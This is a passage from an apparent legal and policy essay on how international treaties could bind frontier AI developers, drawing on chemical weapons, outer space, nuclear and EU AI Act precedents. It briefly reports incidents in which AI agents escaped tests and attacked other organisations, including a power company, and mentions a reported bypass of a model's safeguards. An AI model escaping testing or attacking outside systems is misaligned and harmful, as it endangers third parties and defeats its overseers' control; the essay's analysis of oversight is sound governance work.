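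A similar system for AI could require a licence for the largest training runs, declarations for a band of smaller ones, and a single total for everything else. It would be simpler to run than the chemical system because it would cover far fewer companies. Annual declarations suit chemical plants, which can predict next year's output reasonably well, but an AI developer could plan and finish a training run between two declarations, so it would have to declare each run before starting.

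By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 27 of its 193 parties had not reported any implementing law, and another 36 had laws that covered only some of the basic requirements, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The figures rely on governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 answered the latest request for information. Many of the 27 probably have little chemical industry, which limits the damage. An AI treaty could tolerate similar gaps as long as nobody built a large data centre in a country with such a gap.

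The convention also lets any party demand a "challenge" inspection, at short notice, of any site on another party's territory, but none has ever done so. Openly accusing another government strains diplomatic relations, and the inspectors might find nothing. Drafters of an AI treaty who rely on surprise inspections should expect the same reluctance, particularly between the United States and China.

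Despite its expertise, the OPCW has no authority over AI developers as such. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW has published a report on how AI could help people design harmful chemicals, but cannot require a company in San Francisco to hand over its tests of whether a model can do this. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the United States to punish anyone who makes a chemical weapon with a model's help, but not to test the model.

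### When a state answers for what a company did

If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, China could not normally treat the break-in as an act of the United States. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a company's conduct counts as the state's own in only a few situations: when the company is exercising public powers, acting on the state's instructions or working under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the act as its own. A break-in ordered by the US military would therefore count as an act of the United States, but one that OpenAI's engineers merely failed to foresee would not.

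The United States could still be responsible for its own failure to prevent the break-in. In the classic case, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another state, and it held Canada, not the company, responsible. The underlying duty, called due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private actors under its jurisdiction. A state that has taken those steps has met its duty even if the harm still happens.

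The International Court of Justice gave the fullest recent account of due diligence in its advisory opinion on climate change, adopted unanimously on 23 July 2025. It held that every state has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of due diligence is "stringent" because the danger is serious. What a state must do depends partly on its capabilities, the available science and relevant international standards. It should have suitable laws and enforce them, assess risks beforehand, and notify and consult other states where necessary. It cannot use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay when the potential harm is grave.

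The judges also said that a state may be in breach for its own failure to act on private companies' emissions. This could happen if it fails to regulate companies under its jurisdiction, or if it grants licences for fossil fuel exploration without appropriate action to protect the climate.

Applied to AI, this reasoning would make it hard for a government to defend having no power to stop a dangerous project. The US government could plausibly have called the July 2026 break-in unforeseeable. That excuse would be weaker if a similar accident hit a foreign power grid next year, because the government now knows that agents can escape from a test and still has no mandatory licensing. But the judges were discussing the environment. An AI-run cyber attack would more likely fall under the court's older rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights,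 and a government could deny that it knew.

Suing a government would also be difficult. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state can usually sue them there only with their consent or under a treaty clause that provides it. The claimant must also show a sufficiently direct link between the government's failure and the damage. Any compensation would come after the harm, so it would be worthless if the harm were human extinction.

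A treaty can impose a stricter duty than due diligence. Under a duty to "take appropriate measures", which lawyers call an obligation of conduct, a government can defend itself by showing that it made reasonable efforts. Under an obligation of result, such as a duty to ensure that no training run on its territory exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, a larger run would put the government in breach however hard it had tried to prevent it. A numerical limit suits an obligation of result because the parties don't have to agree on what counts as reasonable effort.

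### The stricter rule for outer space

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each party responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in.

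If a SpaceX satellite breached the treaty, the United States could not escape responsibility by arguing that it had supervised the company carefully. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object, procures the launch or provides the territory for it must also pay for any damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft, whether or not anyone proves fault. The United States passes much of this risk on by requiring launch companies to buy insurance to get a licence.

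In December 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launch four very small satellites because it feared that nobody would be able to track them. Swarm launched them anyway a month later, on an Indian rocket. The FCC settled with the company for $900,000, but nobody could bring the satellites back. As Swarm's home state, the United States was still internationally responsible for the satellites even though it had refused permission, which gave it a good reason to punish the company.

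An AI treaty could copy the space treaty's rule almost word for word, making each party responsible for all frontier training by its companies and requiring it to authorise and supervise every run. That would settle the hypothetical dispute over the Chinese power company, because the United States would have to answer for OpenAI even if its regulators had been careful. Drafters would need to define "national activities" better than the space treaty does, since a run can involve companies and chips in several countries.

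Governments would resist such a clause because of the same liability that would make it effective. Private space activity was tiny in 1967, so accepting responsibility for it cost governments little. Frontier AI is already a mass-market business, and few finance ministries would accept unlimited liability for whatever the models do. Governments would be more likely to accept a clause limited to training above a compute threshold, or to model escapes during testing, than one covering every use of a model.

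### The case for relying on governments

Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that countries could agree to ban superintelligence, with each enforcing the ban at home. He pointed to the concentrated supply of chips and to data centres large enough for satellites to see. If anyone outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the participating countries could respond with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He called this "well within the reach of existing tools of statecraft".

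Binding companies through their governments is enough only if those governments have jurisdiction over every developer, legal tools strong enough to stop one, the will to use those tools, and a way to stop a firm from escaping abroad. If all of these conditions hold, there is little reason to give companies duties of their own under international law.

Jurisdiction is the least doubtful part of this approach. A state can regulate what happens on its territory and, in general, what its own companies do abroad. Google DeepMind is subject to both British and American law, and if a developer rents chips in a third country, that country's government could also intervene. Governments may disagree about who should act first, but nearly every frontier developer has at least one government able to regulate it.

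### What American law allows

Many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them, and the same can be true of rulings made under a treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and ordered a review of their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction was binding law in American courts. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August.

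If an AI treaty's council ordered a halt to a training run in Texas, the developer could argue that the order was not enforceable under US law. The implementing law would have to make such orders enforceable, or require a federal regulator to reissue them in its own name within a day or two. Reissuing them is probably safer, since opponents could attack direct enforcement for handing government power to a foreign body.

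Congress can take a long time to pass a treaty's implementing law, even when most politicians support the treaty. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. The country therefore failed to meet some of its obligations for about three years. A similar delay for AI would cover several generations of models. To avoid this, the Senate could refuse to let the president ratify until Congress had passed the law.

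The same law was at issue in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had spread toxic chemicals on the car, letterbox and front door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault, which states normally handle. The other three would have held the law unconstitutional as applied to her.

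*Bond* would probably do little to protect a frontier developer. Training a model on chips from Taiwan and selling it to customers around the world is interstate and foreign commerce, which Congress can regulate without relying on a treaty. *Bond* would matter more in marginal cases, for example if prosecutors used an AI treaty law against a student running a small experiment. Congress should therefore state exactly which companies and activities the law covers.

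The Fourth Amendment limits inspections in the United States because it protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required American officials to obtain a warrant if the owner of a site refused entry. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, for which officials must show probable cause. Routine visits to declared data centres under an AI treaty should therefore be manageable. A surprise visit based on secret intelligence would be harder, because officials might have to show a judge evidence they would rather not reveal.

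Congress also let the president refuse any chemical inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception in an AI law could cover every developer of frontier models, since American officials already describe those models as matters of national security. Other governments would presumably demand the same exception.

A treaty also can't override the Constitution, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of American civilians abroad. The First Amendment protects scientific speech, so this would be a serious problem for a treaty like MIRI's draft, which would stop people publishing or teaching some AI research. Export regulations already exempt widely disseminated software, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog connects that exemption to First Amendment values. A limit on training compute would be easier to defend than a ban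 on research papers.

### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

In June 2026 the US government used its power over a frontier developer far more quickly than any of this would suggest. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Gizmodo reported that it had less than 90 minutes to comply. The Associated Press confirmed the shutdown that evening and described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models (*Anthropic says it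 has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

The government had no AI licensing law, so it used export rules written mainly for physical goods and technical information, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence, as Just Security explained. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

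Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export rules apply most clearly to model weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, and the rules have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing rules were inadequate. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so no court settled the question.

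The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said this bypass could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair legal process. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

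The episode is good evidence that a determined government can make a frontier developer withdraw a product in hours, but weaker evidence that the same tool could enforce a treaty. The order restricted who could use two finished models but, as Anthropic described it, did not stop the company's American staff from training the next one. An international inspector would be a foreign national, so an order like this would shut out the people a treaty needs to let in. China also couldn't rely on a power that Washington uses in unpublished letters against one company at a time and can withdraw just as quickly.

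The end of the dispute looked more like negotiated regulation. The department first let around 100 American organisations use Mythos again, chosen because they operate and defend critical infrastructure. It let Anthropic redeploy Fable after the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to the letter quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Neither side published the technical changes. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that in the same weeks OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI had received no such order, which suggests that using the power forcefully once makes other firms more cooperative.

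### Governments that need the firms

It is harder to predict whether governments would keep using these powers for the sake of a treaty, because they depend on frontier developers in ways they never depended on makers of chemical weapons. The organisations that regained access to Mythos first were using it to defend critical infrastructure, so a long shutdown would have weakened American cyber defences. The government also reportedly relied on Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, to find the problem.

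Critics complained that the shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks, gave Chinese developers time to catch up. A treaty might require a shutdown lasting years. Governments would face pressure from investors, customers who had built their businesses on the models, and the companies themselves. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

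The main American chemical trade association lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. It warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. Chemical companies also had no market for nerve gas, so the ban didn't reduce their sales, whereas a frontier AI treaty would restrict what developers sell. Similar trade restrictions would help win developers' support for an AI treaty, but only if staying out would cost developers more than the treaty's limits.

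Even a clear domestic law doesn't guarantee enforcement. In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told officials not to enforce it for about a year while he negotiated a deal. A president who disliked an AI treaty could likewise decline to enforce its implementing law without formally withdrawing from the treaty, and the companies would have no reason to object.

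### Enforcement in a one-party state

The Chinese government has clear power over companies and could enforce an order to stop a training run without first going through years of litigation. Since 2023, it has required public AI services that could influence opinion to register. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York against regulators' wishes, the authorities removed its app from Chinese app stores, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion.

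China also has institutions for applying a treaty to private industry. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it has set up central and local bodies to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. But local officials often have a stake in the firms they supervise, because investment and growth help their careers. During China's campaign against air pollution, some officials protected local factories by under-reporting emissions, and officials in Xi'an were caught blocking the sensors of monitoring stations with cotton yarn. The central government had to send its own inspection teams. Officials in a city that was proud of its AI developer might similarly help it falsify a compute declaration.

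The treaty is harder to enforce when the national leadership itself wants to break it. Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In such a case the private firm is a cover, and national laws against it are useless because the government that should enforce them is behind the violation. China has no opposition party, independent courts or free press to expose a secret project, so other states would depend more on inspectors and their own intelligence services.

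Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile for destruction, but inspectors later found 26 gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. Nineteen were still unresolved in March 2026, according to the OPCW, and more than 100 locations might have been part of the programme. The work went badly even with a new government that cooperated. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which are far harder to remove than model weights would be, but learned that someone had taken the cylinders away a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

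The United States could also run a secret military AI project with a private contractor, as it has done with many other weapons. But Congress controls funding, and employees can speak to journalists or sue, so a large violation would be harder to hide for years.

### Firms that try to leave

A developer that objected to the treaty might move abroad. Its weights would fit on a few hard disks and its staff could fly out within days, but its computing power would be much harder to move. A country that wanted to host OpenAI would need gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, whose makers are in countries that might belong to the treaty. Members could refuse to supply the chips, provided they kept track of chips after sale. Miotti conceded that this advantage may not last, since better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could bring superintelligence within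 reach of groups too small to monitor.

Home states can also prosecute their citizens for what they do abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its criminal ban on chemical weapons to its citizens anywhere in the world, so an American engineer who made nerve gas in a foreign laboratory could face trial at home. This duty covers only individuals. An AI treaty should also cover foreign subsidiaries, or a developer could train its models through a subsidiary abroad that hires only local staff. Governments would still need the host country's help to arrest anyone there or shut down the servers.

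Manus, a company founded in China that builds AI agents on other developers' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta. The Chinese government opened a review of whether the sale complied with its export rules. Moving did not put Manus beyond the government's reach, since founders usually have families, property and colleagues at home. Most frontier developers would be even easier to pursue, because they also have data centres and billions of dollars in contracts at home.

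Relocation is a weak threat from a company the size of OpenAI as long as most chip-making countries cooperate, but a stronger one from a small team with stolen or published weights. The threat would also grow if a rich state outside the treaty offered chips and protection, because the developer's home government would then have to pressure that state as well as the company.

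## Placing treaty duties directly on companies

A treaty that works only through governments fails when a government won't enforce it. Governments sometimes decline to enforce even their own laws, as the United States did for about a year with its law against TikTok. Drafters could instead try a direct obligation, a duty that international law places on a company or person and not only on its state. A company that broke this duty would violate international law even if its own government approved.

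Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, objects that international law mostly leaves enforcement to states, although some technology companies have more resources than the countries they operate in. This is a reason to place treaty duties directly on companies, but such duties would address only part of his objection, because they would not give a poor country more inspectors or lawyers.

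### How international law can bind those who never agreed

States generally have only the international duties they consent to, but people can have such duties without consenting, such as the duty not to commit war crimes. Matos (2026) tries to explain how this is possible in *The Imposition of International Obligations on Domestic Non-State Actors*, where "domestic non-state actors" are people and companies that national law would normally govern.

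Matos uses legal scholar Markos Karavias's test for direct obligations on companies. The duty must come from international law and apply to the company's own conduct. Breaking it must make the company itself responsible under international law. Courts must also be able to judge the company under international law, although the duty can exist before a suitable court does. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't meet this test for private firms because the convention itself places its duties on states.

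Lawyers developed the existing explanations of how a treaty can bind those who never signed it mainly for rebel groups, which have duties under the laws of war. The leading explanation is that a state joining a treaty also binds everyone it can legislate for. Matos objects that its supporters do not make clear whether the state imposes the duty on its people or consents on their behalf. If it consents for them, every duty a state accepts might fall on every resident. The explanation also works poorly for a company present in several countries, or for one whose home state never joined the treaty.

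Other lawyers argue that rebel groups have legal personality, so customary law binds them as it binds states. Matos finds this circular, because legal personality usually means having international rights or duties. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese compared rebels to states outside a treaty, which can accept one of its duties in writing. Under that rule, an AI developer could avoid a compute cap by not accepting it. Two further explanations rely on some rebels governing territory or hoping to become the government, so they do not apply to a software company.

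Matos argues that states can impose international duties on people and companies much as a legislature imposes criminal law. On this view, states have the privilege of consent because they are one another's equals. Companies are not the equals of states, so states can bind them without their consent, regardless of the company's nationality or location.

He accepts three restrictions on this power:

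- The treaty must address the duty to the people or companies concerned, and courts should presume that states didn't intend to bind them.
- The duty cannot conflict with peremptory norms, the few rules (such as the ban on genocide) that no treaty can override.
- States must respect one another's sovereignty. If they impose a duty on a firm in a country that opposes it, that country can complain of interference.

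Matos's account fits existing law better than its rivals, though partly because it assumes the power that they try to derive from something else. A sceptic could fairly say that it describes what states do without explaining why they may do it. For a treaty on frontier AI, this weakness matters less than the limit on interference, because France and Brazil could write a duty for OpenAI but could not enforce it in Texas.

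The UN Security Council could avoid much of that problem. Some of its resolutions already make demands of armed groups, and Matos attributes their legal force to the UN Charter, under which the council acts on behalf of all members. By the same reasoning, a resolution could prohibit developers everywhere from exceeding a compute cap. The United States and China can each veto resolutions, so both would still have to agree, but the cap would not need dozens of ratifications.

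### Duties that already reach companies and individuals

Several agreements place duties on someone other than a state, though not all of them fully meet the test for a direct obligation.

| Area | Who has the duty | Main text | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International crimes | Individuals | Customary law; Rome Statute (1998) | National courts; International Criminal Court |
| Nuclear accidents | The plant's operator | Paris Convention (1960); Vienna Convention on nuclear liability (1963) | Usually the courts of the country where the accident happened |
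| Oil spills | The tanker's owner | Civil Liability Convention (1969, revised 1992) | Courts of the country that suffered the damage; port authorities |
| Nuclear material in the EU | Anyone operating a nuclear installation | Euratom Treaty (1957) | European Commission, with appeal to the EU's Court of Justice |

Criminal law is the clearest case of international law binding private parties. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal held that international law binds individuals directly, because "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". American military tribunals later convicted executives of the German companies IG Farben and Krupp, but did not try the companies. The International Criminal Court (ICC) likewise can try only individuals.

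That may not be much of a drawback for a frontier AI treaty. A rich developer could treat a fine as a business cost, but its chief executive could not treat a prison sentence that way. A duty on individuals would also cover a scientist who broke the cap in a government laboratory, where there may be no company to punish.

Courts disagree about whether customary law binds companies as well. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), Eritrean workers sued a Canadian mining company over alleged forced labour, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to dismiss the case. Matos reads the leading judgment as accepting that customary rules can bind companies. He thinks the US Supreme Court has not taken a clear position, although it ruled in 2018 that foreign companies cannot be sued under the Alien Tort Statute, which human rights claimants normally use.

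The nuclear and oil conventions make one company, the plant operator or shipowner, liable for an accident even without fault. That company must carry insurance, and in return can usually limit how much it pays. Victims don't have to work out whether a supplier or contractor was to blame. An AI treaty could similarly make the developer liable for a model's escape, so victims wouldn't have to bring claims against the cloud company or the chip maker. By Karavias's test, these are borderline cases of placing duties directly on companies, since victims normally sue under the national laws that implement the conventions.

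The oil convention also affects ships from countries that never joined, because member states must require proof of insurance from any large oil tanker that uses their ports. A related agreement, the Fund Convention, requires companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea to pay into an international fund for victims, and the fund bills them directly. Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund.

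Liability conventions are a seriously limited model for AI because they mostly deal with damage after it happens. They also give victims nothing if the responsible country has not joined. The Soviet Union had joined neither nuclear liability convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries.

The 1957 treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) comes closer to what an AI treaty would need. It requires anyone who operates an installation using nuclear material to keep records and declare the installation's technical details to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's inspectors can go wherever they need to. If a company refuses an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, or issue one itself in an emergency.

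The Commission can then punish the company without going through a national prosecutor. The treaty allows the Commission to issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside management for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management after the company had exported enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. The company challenged the decision and lost.

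An AI treaty modelled on Euratom could let an international agency take over a data centre's management or cut off its chips. But Euratom's members had already agreed to a common court and executive, and national authorities still help carry out Euratom's orders. Euratom also exempts nuclear material meant for defence, and the United States and China would probably insist on a similar exemption for AI.

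### A treaty on business that still addresses only states

The United Nations has been trying to write a binding treaty on business and human rights since June 2014. The Human Rights Council started the work after a proposal from Ecuador and South Africa, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *UN binding treaty*. Campaigners have long hoped the treaty would place duties on companies themselves, but Matos points out that the draft addresses only states.

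Progress has been slow. The October 2025 session was attended by 63 states, according to CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). The chair announced there that he intended to finish within two years, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026). A year later, a week of talks in Geneva produced only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February 2027, according to *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz.

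The remaining disputes would probably reappear in talks on AI. China, South Africa, the Gulf states and others want the treaty to cover only transnational companies, while the EU, Britain and Brazil want it to cover all companies. According to taz, China and the Gulf states are trying to protect their state-owned firms. An AI treaty limited to transnational companies would cover OpenAI but might leave out a Chinese developer that trained and sold its models at home.

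Governments also disagree about whether victims may sue in the country where a company has its headquarters, and whether investors' rights should take priority over human rights. Until they settle these points, the main global standard is a set of UN principles that companies follow voluntarily. In November 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, again called for a binding treaty. He cited figures that about 70% of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct but only 10% promise to compensate people they harm, according to ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026). After twelve years, governments have not agreed even to regulate companies indirectly, so a UN-wide treaty binding AI developers directly would be much less likely to succeed.

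### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already places duties on frontier developers, including American and Chinese ones. It is a regulation, a kind of EU law that binds companies without national legislation. Member states used treaties to give the EU the power to make such laws. The Act is the nearest working example of states jointly binding AI companies, though it is not itself a treaty.

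*Article 2* of the EU AI Act applies the rules to any provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. These providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyber attacks or loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They must report serious incidents too. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these extra duties.

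The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safety measures, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

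For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. That is about two weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure, so withdrawal from the EU market would probably be the bigger threat.

The office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material. The recipients included Chinese firms, according to the news site Arab48.

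In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents inadequate, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It had not done so by 6 December, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

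The case depends on an exemption in Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". Some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover the model escapes. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

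The Act's wording gives the Commission some support, because providers must also address risks that stem from "the development" of advanced models, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. But real-world testing in the Act means a planned trial outside the laboratory, which fits an accident poorly. If the EU's courts side with the companies, a treaty that copied the exemption would also fail to cover this kind of accident.

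The AI Office also has limited staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organisation Pour Demain recommended in a report that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and judged the planned numbers inadequate. Proceedings could also cause a dispute with Washington, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

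The EU AI Act doesn't ban training above any threshold. If an American developer trained a very large model in Texas and never offered it in Europe, the Commission would have little basis to act, even if the company used the model every day in its own research.

### Testing a draft clause

Suppose sixty states agree to a treaty containing the sentence "No person shall train a model above X", where X is a number of FLOP and "person" includes companies. This wording meets Matos's requirement that a treaty address the people it binds. If a developer then completes a training run of ten times X, the effect of the clause depends mostly on where the developer is based and where it did the training.

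The clause adds little if the home state is a party and willing to act, because prosecutors would use national law and already have the police, courts and jurisdiction they need. It might help if the national law is late or badly drafted, as in the three years when the United States could not carry out all its duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even then, American courts generally assume that a treaty cannot create a federal crime without an act of Congress, so the company might face a court order to stop but no criminal trial.

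If a developer's home state is not a party, it matters where the developer trains its model. A developer that rented chips in a member state would be within reach of that state's courts. If it trained at home, Matos's account would still allow other states to impose the duty, but the home government could object that they were interfering in its affairs. The ICC faces this kind of objection because it can try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States, which is not a member, imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several judges in 2025.

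An ICC-style rule would not help much with a training run in Texas, because nobody commits the banned act on a member's territory. The sixty states would have more success closing the developer's offices in their countries, blocking its sales there, freezing its local bank accounts or arresting an executive who visited. Closing offices and blocking sales would be easiest to defend legally, because governments can set conditions for companies that want to do business in their countries, as the EU already does.

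The hardest case is a party that refuses to prosecute. The ICC can take over a case if a national government is unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute it, and an AI treaty could give an international court the same backup role. The treaty could also require each party to either prosecute suspects or extradite them, as the 1984 UN Convention against Torture does. Belgium sued under that convention when Senegal was sheltering Chad's former dictator Hissène Habré. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ordered Senegal to prosecute or extradite him, and a special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

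Victims had first filed complaints against Habré in Senegal in 2000. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a case that slow finished, and a state cannot extradite a company. An agency with Euratom's powers would move faster, since it could order the developer to stop without waiting for a prosecutor. But its officials would still need someone to let them into the data centre. A direct duty lets an outside body decide that a company has broken the rules, but the state where the data centre is located keeps the power to enter it and seize chips.

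The clause would still have some effect even in a state that refused to enforce it. The developer could not defend itself abroad by arguing that its own government had approved the run. Its insurers, investors and foreign customers might not want to be involved in a violation of international law, and its engineers would have to be careful about where they travelled.

### Consent, company rights and courts

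The main democratic objection is that direct duties could bind companies to a rule their own country's legislature had rejected. Matos therefore advises states to use direct duties only where there is a distinct international interest that national law cannot protect well enough. Preventing a system that could cause a global catastrophe would plausibly qualify. The objection is weaker in a state that joined the treaty, because its constitution will normally have required some form of approval, and much stronger in a state that stayed out. This is another reason to rely on conditions for market access instead of criminal charges in states that stayed out.

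Matos argues that companies shouldn't have a formal vote on international law, since they exist to pursue particular interests and have no mechanism for balancing those against everyone else's, but he does recommend consulting them. Consultation seems right for AI because the developers know best how to count training compute, though it would also give them a chance to push X upwards.

Companies also have rights in international law. Investment treaties let foreign investors take governments to arbitration, and banning a profitable activity can lead to such claims. The Swedish utility Vattenfall started a case against Germany after the government ordered the early closure of nuclear plants, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion as part of a wider settlement. Frontier data centres cost billions, so a treaty party that stopped a foreign-owned training project could face a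 very large compensation claim.

Drafters could reduce the risk by providing that the AI treaty overrides investment treaties between its members, though an investor from a non-member country could still bring a claim. But investors' treaty rights also weaken the argument that companies cannot have international duties. If OpenAI can sue a government under a treaty it never signed, there is no obvious reason in principle why another treaty could not impose a duty on it. That other treaty would have to do so expressly. In a dispute over water services in Argentina, a tribunal rejected the government's claim that a private investor had an international duty to supply drinking water, partly because nobody had addressed such a duty to investors.

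The lack of a court is a practical problem more than a legal one. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and the International Criminal Court tries only individuals. International courts can try companies if states let them. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed court, convicted a Beirut newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000. A permanent court for AI companies would be expensive, and Matos warns that it would need help from states to collect evidence and enforce judgments.

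National courts could hear cases against developers first, if the treaty required every member to open its courts to such cases. For urgent decisions, an agency with appeals to a small tribunal would suit AI better than a criminal court, because a training run can end before a trial begins. Treaty members would have to give the agency authority over their own developers, including the power to act when members objected. Euratom's six founders did this in 1957, when most of their nuclear industry was still only planned. The United States and China, however, would be giving up control over companies they already regard as essential to their security.

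## Companies as signatories of contracts and pledges

Companies can also take on duties by agreeing to them. Sometimes a company signs a contract with an international body, and a tribunal can hold it to the terms. Frontier developers have mostly signed political commitments, which have no legal force, and a company that drops one usually faces at most criticism. No frontier developer has yet signed a contract under a treaty, but satellite operators and mining companies have.

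### A treaty for states and a second agreement for firms

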